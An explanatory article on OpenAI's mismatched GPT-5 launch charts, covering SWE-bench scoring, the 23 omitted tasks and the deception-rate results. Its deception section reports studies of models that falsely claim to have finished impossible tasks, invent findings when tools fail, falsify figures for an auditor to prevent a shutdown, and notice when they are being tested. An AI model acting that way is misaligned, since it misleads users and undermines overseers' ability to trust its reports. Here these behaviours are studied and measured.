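# The misleading bar charts in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch livestream

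## The livestream of 7 August 2025 and OpenAI's response

GPT-5 is a large language model, a program that produces text and computer code in reply to written requests. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 7 August 2025 and presented it that day in a livestream on YouTube. At least two charts in the livestream had bars whose heights did not match the numbers on them. One compared GPT-5's coding ability with that of older OpenAI models, and another compared how often the models deceive their users. Viewers noticed the error in the coding chart during the stream, the press reported the story within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted a mistake the same day.

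### The models, the benchmark and the bars

OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as its most capable model yet. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. On launch day, Goldman (2025) asked in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* whether the model would be enough to keep the company ahead of its rivals. GPT-5 can answer directly or first work through a long internal chain of reasoning. OpenAI's charts label these modes "without thinking" and "with thinking".

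The charts compared GPT-5 with two earlier models, o3 and GPT-4o. The o3 model reasons before it answers. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model from May 2024 that had been ChatGPT's default.

AI companies support their launches with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts so that people can compare the scores. The coding chart used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that engineers have checked. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* explains that the model receives a code repository (the files that make up a software project) and a description of a problem, and must write a patch, a change to the code that solves the problem. Tests then show whether the patch works. The scores on the chart were for a single attempt at each problem, so a score of 70% means that the model solved seven problems in ten on its first try.

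Most people compare the lengths of the bars in a chart before they read the numbers, so a bar for 60% has to be twice as high as a bar for 30%. Some designers start the vertical axis above zero, which critics often complain about because it makes small differences look large. Even on those charts, higher numbers get taller bars and bars of equal height represent equal numbers, but the coding chart broke both of these rules.

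### How viewers caught the errors

The coding chart appeared about five minutes into the video. *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025), a same-day critique by the data visualisation site FlowingData, pointed out that the bar for 69.1% (o3) was the same height as the bar for 30.8% (GPT-4o), and that the bar for 52.8% (GPT-5 without thinking) was taller than both. The deception chart appeared at about 30 minutes, and its bar for 50.0 was shorter than its bar for 47.4.

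Some of the earliest reactions are on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The site frontpage holds a copy of the main GPT-5 thread from when it was about two hours old, and the coding chart had already drawn many comments by then. One user asked why the bars and numbers on "their very first eval" did not line up. Another, mtlynch, posted a screenshot and went through the mismatched bars one at a time. A third had paused the stream to make sure the mistake was real. Someone offered the familiar explanation that OpenAI had started the axis above zero to exaggerate its lead, and someone else pointed out almost at once that no choice of axis puts 52 above 69.

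The AI researcher Ege Erdil posted a screenshot on X and ranked it "among the worst chart crimes of the century", a remark that Futurism's *Off the Charts* quoted. "Chart crime" is slang for a chart that misrepresents its data, whether by accident or on purpose. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) shared the coding chart and, an hour later, the deception chart, with the comment "really killing these charts today".

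The Verge covered both charts that day. Peters (2025), in *OpenAI gets caught vibe graphing*, pointed out the irony of a botched scale on a slide about deception. The headline plays on "vibe coding", slang for letting an AI write software without looking closely at the result. Hacker News users had already come up with "vibecharted". A parody site, Vibechart, soon appeared with a bar chart whose heights did not match its numbers. At first it mocked only the coding chart. A commenter then suggested adding the deception chart, and the person who had posted the site to Hacker News replied that it was now there. According to a moderator's note in the thread, which frontpage also preserves, the parody spent 14 hours on the Hacker News front page even though some users had flagged it as repetitive.

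### What OpenAI said

Altman first responded on X on 7 August, and a user pasted his response into a Hacker News thread that was then two hours old. Altman called the episode "a mega chart screwup from us", joked about GPT-6, and added "correct on the blog though", referring to OpenAI's launch post, "Introducing GPT-5". He mentioned one screwup but did not say which chart he meant or what had caused it. He probably meant the coding chart, since the Hacker News user posted his words under the discussion of that chart.

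An OpenAI marketing employee separately apologised for an "unintentional chart crime" and said the company had fixed the chart in the launch post. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* identified the employee as the person who runs OpenAI's official account. The apology covers the livestream, but the remark about a fix is harder to reconcile with what Altman had written.

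The fullest statement came on 8 August, when Altman took questions on Reddit. The charts were a minor topic there. Most of the anger was about GPT-5 itself: OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, and the automatic switch that decides which version of GPT-5 handles a request had failed for part of launch day, which by Altman's own account made the model seem "way dumber". OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back. On the charts, Altman made three separate claims:

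- On one slide the numbers were accurate and the bars were wrong. "On another slide we screwed up numbers," Altman continued, in the answer that Tech.co quoted.
- The cause was tired staff working late. "Human error got in the way," Altman wrote, adding that much of a livestream comes together in its last hours.
- The launch post and the system card, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests, were accurate. VentureBeat reported this together with the explanation about tired staff.

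The first of these claims is the most useful because it separates two opposite mistakes. Altman did not name the slides, but they are easy to identify. The numbers on the coding chart match the ones OpenAI published elsewhere, so its bars were drawn wrong. On the deception chart, the bar for GPT-5 was right but its label was wrong. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* compared the video with the deception chart on OpenAI's website and found that the published figure for GPT-5, 16.5%, fitted the height of the bar in the video.

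Altman did not explain how either error got onto its slide or say whether anyone had reviewed the slides before the broadcast. OpenAI put correct charts on its website, but Futurism reported that the original charts were still in the livestream video.

### Whether the launch post was ever wrong

Altman said on both days that the launch post was right. The marketing employee said that OpenAI had fixed it, which suggests that it had been wrong. Much of the press repeated the employee's version. Tech.co wrote that OpenAI had "edited and fixed" the post, and PC Gamer wrote that the company had since put updated charts on its website. The difference matters because people cite the launch post afterwards. A wrong bar there would have put a false figure in the company's own record of the launch, which is more serious than an embarrassing slide.

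The best evidence comes from people who looked at the launch post that day. In the Hacker News thread that frontpage copied, several users checked the post while others were still arguing over the screenshot. croemer shared a picture of the plot there and concluded that only the bars in the stream were wrong. arjie guessed that someone had made a mistake in the presentation, because the launch site "has it correct". A third user told a doubter to look at the website, where the chart was right. These comments all appeared within roughly two hours of the thread's first post.

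Other commenters that day did mention a correction. One user in that thread wrote that OpenAI had shown a bad graph on stream, "which they have since fixed". Kellogg introduced the coding chart by writing "they corrected this already". Users in the Vibechart thread also reported that OpenAI had fixed the charts on its site. None of these people described a wrong chart on the launch post itself. They had seen a wrong chart in the video and then a correct one on the website, and could easily have assumed that OpenAI had replaced one with the other. Some of the reporters may have made the same assumption.

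The employee's account is harder to dismiss, because it came from someone inside the company with reason to know. A wrong version may have been online briefly around publication, or the employee may have been speaking loosely or meant some other detail of the page. Later copies of the launch post cannot settle the question, because OpenAI could have edited the page before they were saved. Only a copy from the first minutes could, and none has come to light. On the available evidence, Altman's account is more likely for the coding chart. If a wrong version did exist, it was gone within about two hours.

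### Whether GPT-5 drew the charts

The suspicion that GPT-5 had made the chart began as a joke. Under the first screenshot on Hacker News, one user imagined the prompt: "GPT-5, please generate a slideshow for your launch presentation." Others stated outright that GPT-5 had made it. The joke was easy to make because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* lists interpreting a chart among the model's strengths.

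Journalists were more careful at first. FlowingData observed that OpenAI had not said whether ChatGPT made the charts. Peters called it unclear in the first version of the Verge story, and Futurism wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed it. PC Gamer raised the suspicion in its headline, though the article leaned towards plain incompetence as the explanation. As the claim was repeated, writers stopped expressing doubt. Walker, who runs a team of data analysts at Carta, a financial software company, treated the charts as the model's own work in *GPT-5 Commits Chart Crimes and That Is a Relief* and joked that the job was safe for now. A later summary in WIRED also says that the model generated the charts.

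There is very little evidence that an OpenAI model made the charts. No one at OpenAI has said so, and no file, prompt or account from inside the company suggests it. People found the idea plausible because OpenAI sells a product that makes this kind of mistake. Some users ran small tests. One showed o3 the coding chart and asked whether it was a good plot for a presentation, and o3 praised the clear labels and missed the error. Another told GPT-5 that the deception chart contained a mistake and asked it to find the mistake. GPT-5 picked out the right pair of bars but described the taller one as the shorter. The tests suggest that OpenAI's models would have been bad at catching the errors in these slides, but they are not evidence of who made the charts.

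Altman was in a position to know what had happened, although he also had an interest in keeping the blame away from a new product. The coding chart partly supports his account. Several people in the Vibechart thread on frontpage noticed that o3's bar was exactly as high as GPT-4o's, which is what happens when someone duplicates a bar, changes the label and forgets to change the height. A related theory is that the designers used dummy bars to prevent leaks and never replaced them all. Either way, the mistake would be limited to particular bars, which fits another viewer's observation that the second chart on the same slide was drawn to scale.

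One commenter reasonably objected to the copying theory, asking why a professional team would draw bars by hand when ordinary chart software calculates their heights from the data. Most likely, as another user had suggested, the team was short of time and wanted the slides to look better than a spreadsheet's charts. Haste would also explain another mistake in the broadcast. When the presenters had GPT-5 explain how wings produce lift, it repeated the well-known myth that air must cross the longer upper surface in the same time as the air below, and nobody on stage corrected it.

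Human error is the better-supported explanation, but it could include failing to catch a mistake made by AI, a possibility that Altman's critics and defenders tend to overlook. One Hacker News user imagined an employee asking ChatGPT to liven up a dull slide deck and then missing a bad edit. Altman's answer does not rule this out, because he did not say what software his staff used to make the slides.

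## The coding chart and the 23 omitted tasks

The coding slide was titled "SWE-bench Verified: Software engineering" and had three bars. The lower part of GPT-5's bar was light pink and labelled 52.8, the score without thinking. A darker part on top added 22.1 points for thinking, bringing the total to 74.9. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were pink outlines labelled 69.1 and 30.8. Kellogg posted a written description of these colours and labels with the screenshot.

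With thinking, GPT-5 scored 5.8 percentage points higher than o3, but without thinking it scored 16.3 points lower. Anyone who looked only at the bars would have concluded that o3 was no better at coding than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5 beat them both even without thinking.

### Whether one wrong bar explains the slide

Altman said that one slide had accurate numbers and wrong bars, but a single wrong bar would explain everything viewers noticed. If o3's bar were drawn at GPT-4o's height and the rest were drawn to scale, the o3 and GPT-4o bars would be equally tall, and the 52.8 part of GPT-5's bar would be taller than either. Stretching GPT-4o's bar to o3's height would not explain the chart, because the 52.8 part would then be shorter than both of the others.

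The table gives the heights under this assumption, with GPT-4o's bar as one unit.

| Bar | Score on the label | Correct height | Height on the slide (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 74.9 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| o3 | 69.1 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 52.8 part comes out 1.71 times as tall as o3's bar. Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* described it as "nearly twice as tall", which is close enough for a reporter judging by eye. GPT-5's bar may also have been slightly too tall. The last column is an inference from the labels and such descriptions, and someone would have to measure the bars in a video frame to confirm it.

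Edward Tufte, an American statistician known for his books on charts, proposed a measure for this kind of distortion, the lie factor:

lie factor = size of the effect as drawn ÷ size of the effect in the data

An accurately drawn chart has a lie factor of 1. The most important effect on this slide was GPT-5's lead over o3. GPT-5's score of 74.9 is 8.4% higher than o3's 69.1. If o3's bar was only as tall as a bar for 30.8, GPT-5's bar was 143% taller than o3's. Dividing 143 by 8.4 gives a lie factor of about 17.

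Starting the axis above zero, a common trick, would have exaggerated the lead just as much only if the axis had started at about 65%. The 52.8 and 30.8 bars would then not have been visible.

The lie factor also understates the problem, since it measures how much a chart exaggerates a difference and is awkward to apply when the chart reverses one. GPT-5 without thinking scored 24% lower than o3, yet its part of the bar was about 71% taller. o3's short bar also hid its improvement on GPT-4o, the second-largest gap between any two models after the one between GPT-5 with thinking and GPT-4o.

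### The corrected chart

On the chart in OpenAI's launch post, o3's bar is the correct height, about 92% of GPT-5's. PC Gamer wrote that the slide had suggested "total dominance" when GPT-5 was only marginally better than o3. The correct chart also makes GPT-5 without thinking look worse, because its part of the bar now ends well below the top of o3's.

GPT-5 and o3 worked from slightly different instructions, which matters when reading the remaining gap of 5.8 points. In its post for developers, OpenAI reported that it gave GPT-5 a short prompt to check its solutions thoroughly, and that the same prompt did not help o3. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 reached its score with 22% less output text than o3 and 45% fewer tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command). A chart of scores cannot show this efficiency, which would matter to many programmers as much as the extra points.

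### The missing tasks and Claude Opus 4.1

Correcting the bar did not end the argument, because OpenAI had written in a note under the chart that all its SWE-bench runs "use a fixed subset of n=477 verified tasks". The full benchmark has 500 tasks, and OpenAI itself had released it a year earlier in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

OpenAI probably added the note to the launch post between 9 and 11 August. A copy of the post saved on 9 August does not have the note, but this is weak evidence because the copy comes from an unofficial mirror site. By 11 August a user on X was asking where the 23 missing problems were, in a post that PC Gamer reproduced.

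The omission was not new. The post for developers and the GPT-5 system card are both dated launch day. The post names all 23 tasks in a footnote, and the system card has a section headed "SWE-bench Verified (N=477)". A reader of either document could have learned about the smaller set, but someone who saw only the livestream or the main launch post probably could not.

OpenAI explained the omission in two slightly different ways. In the caption to the developers' chart, it described the 23 as problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", and in the footnote as problems that "could not run" there. By "solutions", OpenAI probably meant the benchmark's reference solutions, the fixes that human programmers originally made, though a suspicious reader could take the caption to mean that GPT-5's own solutions kept failing. The reference solutions are known to be correct,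 so if they fail on OpenAI's computers, something is wrong with the setup there, and the task can't be used to judge the model.

The list looks like the result of this kind of technical trouble. Seven of the tasks come from matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and four from Sphinx, a tool for producing documentation. The remaining 12 come from six other software projects.

Critics suspected that OpenAI had left out the tasks to beat Anthropic, one of its main rivals. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's 74.9% was 0.4 points higher, and OpenAI's launch post called the result a new state of the art. PC Gamer reported that some observers wondered about this motive, and that the suspicion had caught the attention of Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company. Miah (2025) made the case at more length in *AI Ethics*. He called the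 477 tasks a "hand selected, tailored subset" and argued that people should hold OpenAI to the same standard as other companies and count every missing task as a failure.

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the two scores side by side and reported that GPT-5 had outperformed Opus 4.1, without mentioning the 23 omitted tasks.

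### How much the 23 tasks could change

A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved about 357 of them. The number need not be whole, because a laboratory can run each task several times and average the results. For the system card, for instance, OpenAI averaged over four tries per task. The two extreme cases for the full benchmark follow directly:

- If GPT-5 failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score would be 357.3 out of 500, or about 71.5%. Miah gives 71.4%, having rounded down.
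- If it solved all 23, its score would be 380.3 out of 500, or about 76.1%.

Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies between the two and corresponds to 372.5 tasks. GPT-5 needed to solve 16 of the 23 omitted tasks to be ahead; with 15, the two models would have tied after rounding. Sixteen out of 23 is 70%, slightly below GPT-5's success rate on the tasks that OpenAI did run. GPT-5 would therefore have kept its lead if the missing tasks were about as hard as the others, but lost it if they were clearly harder.

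Five weeks later, on 15 September, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5 for programming in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). It said there that it had fixed the problem behind the 23 omitted tasks and now reported results on all 500. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives the new scores as 72.8% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex. By OpenAI's own figures for the full set, GPT-5 was 1.7 points behind Opus 4.1, and GPT-5-Codex only matched it.

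The 23 omitted tasks may well have been harder than average, but the September score of 72.8% alone cannot prove it. That score is 364 tasks, about seven more than GPT-5 had solved in August, so it would have solved only about seven of the 23 if OpenAI changed nothing else between the two runs. However, small changes in settings can move a score by a point or so. One such setting is verbosity, which controls how long the model's answers are. OpenAI ran the tests in the system card at a higher verbosity than the 74.9% run and cautioned there that this can change the results.

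A gap as small as 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500, also means little. If the 500 tasks are a sample of all the coding problems a model might be given, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The two models could easily have ranked in the opposite order on another 500 tasks of the same kind. The critics were right that OpenAI had not shown GPT-5 to be the best model on the benchmark, but 74.5% against 72.8% is weak evidence that Opus 4.1 was better at coding.

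### Tests by other organisations

Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations of AI models, tested 13 of them in August 2025. According to its *SWE-bench Benchmark*, GPT-5 came first, solving 68.8% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 65.0%. Vals AI did not mention Opus 4.1 in its results, so the test does not show whether GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 was ahead.

The test does show how much the scores depend on the software around a model. A language model cannot open files or run programs by itself. Developers connect it to an agent, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it, and each company normally builds its own. Vals AI used the same agent, SWE-agent, for every model and allowed at most 150 steps per task. With this setup, o3 scored 49.8%, compared with 69.1% in OpenAI's own test, and GPT-5's lead over o3 grew from 5.8 points to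 19.

The choice of agent therefore changed o3's score by 19 points, while leaving out 23 tasks can change any model's score by at most 4.6. Vals AI also mentioned Anthropic's claim that its custom agent improved accuracy by ten percentage points. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a score from their own agent, so the difference in agents, as well as in the number of tasks, makes the scores hard to compare.

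Another outside figure for GPT-5 comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists a launch-day entry that combined GPT-5 with the OpenHands agent and solved 71.8% of the tasks. That is close to the 71.5% that GPT-5 gets if every omitted task counts as a failure, but the agreement is probably a coincidence, since the agent was different. These differences matter less now that the leading models solve nearly every task in the benchmark. The top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was 97% in September 2026.

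### Whether OpenAI chose the tasks to win

The best reply to the charge of cherry-picking is that OpenAI had already left out the same tasks in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1, an earlier model for developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists 23 omitted tasks in its footnotes, and every name matches the GPT-5 list. OpenAI had therefore fixed its selection about four months before Anthropic released Opus 4.1, so it could not have chosen the tasks to beat that model's score.

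A fixed list could still favour OpenAI's models by accident, and there is a hint of this in the September result. The strongest version of the accusation implies something very different, that OpenAI removed tasks after seeing which ones GPT-5 failed.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes leaving out tasks as "a fairly common practice" among AI developers. Anthropic itself had used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though it later fixed its setup and ran all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own evaluations, and has found that the usual causes are incompatible software versions and tests that need internet access.

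Epoch AI also checked how much its omissions matter. On one public leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, scored 59.9% with all tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 omitted tasks. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16 in some run, so most of them were not impossible. This suggests that leaving out tasks generally matters little, but it does not settle the GPT-5 comparison. Epoch AI left out fewer tasks than OpenAI, and a change that is negligible for most purposes can still affect which model ranks higher when the scores are 74.9% and 74.5%.

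Miah also accused OpenAI of quietly editing its o3 launch post after critics complained. He believed that OpenAI had later added the 477-task sentence that now appears under the post's coding chart. He may be right about that sentence. The post lists several updates, none of which mentions it, so OpenAI could have added it at any time. Further down, though, OpenAI (2025) has a separate footnote about excluding 23 samples that its infrastructure could not run. It is not clear when the sentence or the footnote first appeared.

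Even if OpenAI did add the sentence in August, it had already published the same information elsewhere. A copy of its *o3 and o4 mini system card* saved in July 2025, before the GPT-5 launch, has exactly the same sentence. So does its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models released in the same month as GPT-5. OpenAI evidently copied this standard wording from one document to the next. It had used the same 477 tasks for o3's launch as for the GPT-5 slide, which explains why o3's score was identical in both, a match that Miah had found suspicious. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 was therefore fair in this respect, as Miah accepted.

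The remaining criticism is that OpenAI disclosed less about the effect of the omission for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.1. When it announced GPT-4.1, OpenAI wrote that the model's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if the 23 tasks were "conservatively scored as 0". Claude 3.7 had already scored 62.3%, so GPT-4.1 was not competing for first place and the lower figure did little harm. For GPT-5, OpenAI published the list of tasks again but left out the conservative score. By the same method, it would have been 71.5%, three points below Opus 4.1, yet the launch post claimed a new state of the art.

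## The deception chart

About 25 minutes after the coding chart, OpenAI showed a slide on how often its models deceive their users. One pair of bars, headed "Coding deception", was labeled 50.0 for GPT-5 with thinking and 47.4 for o3. Kellogg transcribed the axis as "Deception rate (%)". The labels made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3, the older model. The bars were correct, but GPT-5's label was wrong, and the model was actually far less deceptive than o3.

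### What the slide measured

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model is deceptive when its response to the user "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". By this definition, a model deceives the user if it reports running a test it never ran, but not if it only gets a sum wrong.

OpenAI thinks this behaviour comes partly from training. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward when a grader approves of its output. If the grader can't tell real success from a confident claim of success, the model can learn to claim success when it has failed. OpenAI had seen o3 claim to have finished tasks that it hadn't.

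In an example from the launch post, a user asks a model to switch on a computer's Wi-Fi radio with a particular piece of code and to report once the radio is on. In its reasoning, the model works out that the code does not exist and that the job is impossible, but it then tells the user that the radio is enabled. The post also shows an answer from after OpenAI had taken steps against deception, in which the model explains that it has no access to the radio and shows how the user could switch it on.

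In the coding test, OpenAI gave the model a programming job with an obstacle it could not overcome, such as missing network access, missing hardware or a job too large to complete. The honest response is to admit that the job could not be done. The deception rate is the percentage of responses classified as deceptive. When OpenAI split the results by type of obstacle, GPT-5 had a lower deception rate than o3 on 10 of the 11 types.

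Another pair of bars on the slide, "CharXiv missing image", came from a simpler test. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and asked the questions anyway. o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% for GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same kinds of situation. It gave the model impossible coding tasks, broken tools and requests with missing content, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do what the user wanted. The low rates show that this training worked on the problems it targeted, but they are weaker evidence about how honest GPT-5 is elsewhere.

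### The wrong label

PC Gamer described o3's bar as roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's. If the labels had been right, o3's bar would have been about 5% shorter than GPT-5's. The bar heights match GPT-5's published deception rate of 16.5%, since o3's rate of 47.4% is 2.9 times as high. The slide's label for GPT-5 was about three times the published rate. The system card gives the same results in rounded form, 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3.

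The presenter also contradicted the label. According to an automatic transcript of the livestream on Coconote, a note-taking app, the head of OpenAI's safety training team said that GPT-5 is "significantly less deceptive" than o3 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The label gave GPT-5 a higher deception rate than o3, at 50.0% against 47.4%.

The rest of the slide rules out an explanation some viewers considered, that the bars and labels were both right and OpenAI had deliberately given the better result a taller bar because less deception is better. The missing-image bars were in proportion, with GPT-5's bar, labelled 9.0, a small fraction of the height of o3's, labelled 86.7. A user in the Vibechart thread on frontpage made the same objection and mentioned another pair, 4.8 and 2.1, where the larger number also had the taller bar.

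### Where the 50.0 came from

Nobody at OpenAI has publicly explained the number. Altman acknowledged the error when he said the company had got the numbers wrong on "another slide", but he did not explain how it happened.

Users in the Vibechart thread made several guesses about the error. One estimated by eye that GPT-5's bar was at about 15% and suggested that someone had typed 50 instead of 15. Another replied that the 1 and the 0 are at opposite ends of a keyboard, and a third proposed that someone had misheard "fifteen" as "fifty". Neither a typo nor a mishearing explains why the intended number would have been 15 when the published figure is 16.5. Someone else thought the label should have read 5.0, but a bar for 5.0 would be only about a tenth as tall as o3's. The user who came closest found the 17% in the system card and concluded that the slide was mislabelled.

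The number could also have been a placeholder that nobody replaced, or a result from an earlier version of the model. Someone probably entered it by hand, since ordinary chart software would have made the bar match its label.

### The other deception results

The table compares the wrong label with the results OpenAI published. All rates are percentages, and the last column shows how many times higher o3's rate was.

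| Test | GPT-5 with thinking | o3 | o3 ÷ GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks, as labelled on the slide | 50.0 | 47.4 | 0.9 |
| Impossible coding tasks, corrected | 16.5 | 47.4 | 2.9 |
| Missing images (CharXiv) | 9.0 | 86.7 | 9.6 |
| Broken browsing tools | 11 | 61 | 5.5 |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 2.1 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

In the browsing test, OpenAI asked questions that required a web search and made the search tool fail. A model was deceptive if it invented findings instead of reporting the failure.

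The system card also has results for AbstentionBench, a set of questions that includes many with false premises or no possible answer. The score measures how often the model declines to answer when it should, so higher is better. GPT-5 scored 0.53 and o3 scored 0.44. This is a much smaller improvement than in the other tests, and GPT-5 still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined.

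The traffic figures matter most to ordinary users, since few people give a chatbot tasks that are impossible by design. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor checked each model's chain of reasoning and flagged responses that seemed deceptive. In a test on an internal set of conversations, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses.

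These two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The monitor flagged 21 of every 1,000 GPT-5 responses. If 81% of those were deceptive, that makes 17, and if those 17 were 84% of all the deceptive responses, the true number was about 20. The same calculation for o3 turns 48 flagged responses into about 46. However, the calculation assumes the monitor is as accurate on real traffic as in the check. If deception was more common in the internal set than in real use, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags on real traffic, and the true rates are lower than these estimates.

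GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category of deception. It sometimes decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required them. OpenAI added that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite, so it is debatable whether the behaviour is deception.

### How far the rates depend on definitions

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* shows how much such a judgement can matter. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined GPT-5 before its release in scenarios designed to tempt it into deception. The system card reported that GPT-5 acted deceptively in roughly 4% of these trials and o3 in 8%. Apollo later adopted a stricter definition of deception for one scenario, the "Impossible Coding Task". GPT-5's rate in that scenario fell from 57% to 2.1%. (The match with the 2.1% for real traffic is a coincidence.)

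The model was the same, but the rule for counting deception had changed, which also lowered the overall rates to 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3. GPT-5's rate was still about half of o3's, so the comparison between the models changed much less than the rates themselves. A claim such as "GPT-5 deceives users 16.5% of the time" means little without the test and the definition of deception used.

The wording of a task can matter as much. In another of Apollo's scenarios, the model had to report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to shut down the organisation it was working for. GPT-5 reported false values in about 3% of trials when its instructions only gave it a goal, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. The o3 model was almost always honest in both versions. OpenAI's launch post described GPT-5 as less deceptive than o3 "across the board",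 which was true of the tests discussed there but not of this one.

Apollo Research also found that in 48% of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how the task would be graded, and in 14% it recognised a test of its honesty or ethics. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaves better in such tests than in ordinary use.

OpenAI ran into similar problems of definition when it repeated its tests on later models. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, answered questions about missing images more often than its predecessors did. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes this partly to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which do not allow the model to say that the image is missing. In some coding tasks, GPT-5.2 received code that did not match the description, and it tended to write the entire program from scratch. OpenAI called this "arguably benign", because the model made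 a real attempt and did not falsely claim success.

OpenAI has also expanded its list of deceptive behaviours. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds two, one of which is asking the user for unnecessary confirmation, which many people would sooner call annoying than deceptive. Deception rates from different system cards are therefore hard to compare unless OpenAI has run the old and new models on the same test.

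### Whether the errors were deliberate

On launch day, both charts seemed to favour GPT-5. The coding chart made a small lead over o3 look large. The deception chart showed viewers a bad number on a short bar, so it looked as if OpenAI had shrunk the bar to hide a poor result. The person who posted Vibechart to Hacker News called the charts dishonest and argued that several errors in one presentation were enough to judge the presenters' credibility. Another user said that people at the top of their field do not make sloppy mistakes.

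The published rate was 16.5%, so the short bar was accurate and the false label hid one of GPT-5's better safety results. Some of the press missed this. Tech.co wrote that the graphs made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was, when the label made it look worse.

One error made GPT-5 look better and the other made it look worse. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not falsify both slides to impress its audience, since a company doing that would not triple its own model's deception rate. It also suggests that nobody was checking the slides carefully, because even a team looking only for mistakes that hurt the product should have caught the 50.0.

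The pattern is much weaker evidence about the coding slide on its own. The two mistakes were of different kinds, a wrong bar and a wrong label, and different people may have made them. If someone had shortened o3's bar on purpose and a colleague had mistyped a number on another slide, the result would have looked the same. There are also only two errors. If careless mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt, two of them will point in opposite directions only half the time, so this pattern would not have been especially likely under carelessness either.

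Other evidence suggests that the distortion on the coding slide was not deliberate. The correct scores were printed on the slide, so anyone who read them could see that the bars were wrong. Later in the livestream, a research lead at OpenAI read both scores aloud, 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for o3, according to the transcript on Coconote. OpenAI is unlikely to have announced the figures if it was trying to hide how close the models were. The distortion was also too crude to be useful, and starting the axis above zero would have exaggerated the lead less obviously.

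A few users suggested that OpenAI had made obvious mistakes on purpose to get people talking. The direction of the errors is not evidence against this theory, because any visible mistake would attract attention. But there is no evidence for it either, and falsely claiming that a new model deceives its users half the time would be a strange way to advertise it. Carelessness remains the more likely explanation for both charts, though for the coding chart, the printed and spoken scores are stronger evidence of carelessness than the mistake in the deception chart.

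## Disputed charts from other AI labs and the debate over trust

Viewers could spot the error on each of OpenAI's two slides by comparing a bar with its label. Critics have also disputed charts from other labs on which every label may well have been correct. A lab can choose a comparison that favours its own model, or set an axis range that makes a gap look bigger or smaller than it is. Critics accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of an unfair comparison in February 2025, and complained about the axes on a chart from Anthropic in July 2026.

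### xAI's Grok 3 chart

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the company's new model had scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Its chart compared this with 86.6% for OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting.

xAI scored Grok 3 on its most frequent answer across 64 attempts at each problem, a method called "cons@64", short for consensus at 64, while the o3-mini score was based on a single attempt at each problem.

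Voting can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model gets the right answer to a problem in 26 of 64 attempts, and its 38 wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. Scored on single attempts, it would earn about 41% of the credit for that problem. With voting it earns full credit, because the right answer is the most common one. Voting doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake, and in this example it requires running the model 64 times.

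Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives both sets of scores:

| Model | Single attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | not on xAI's chart |

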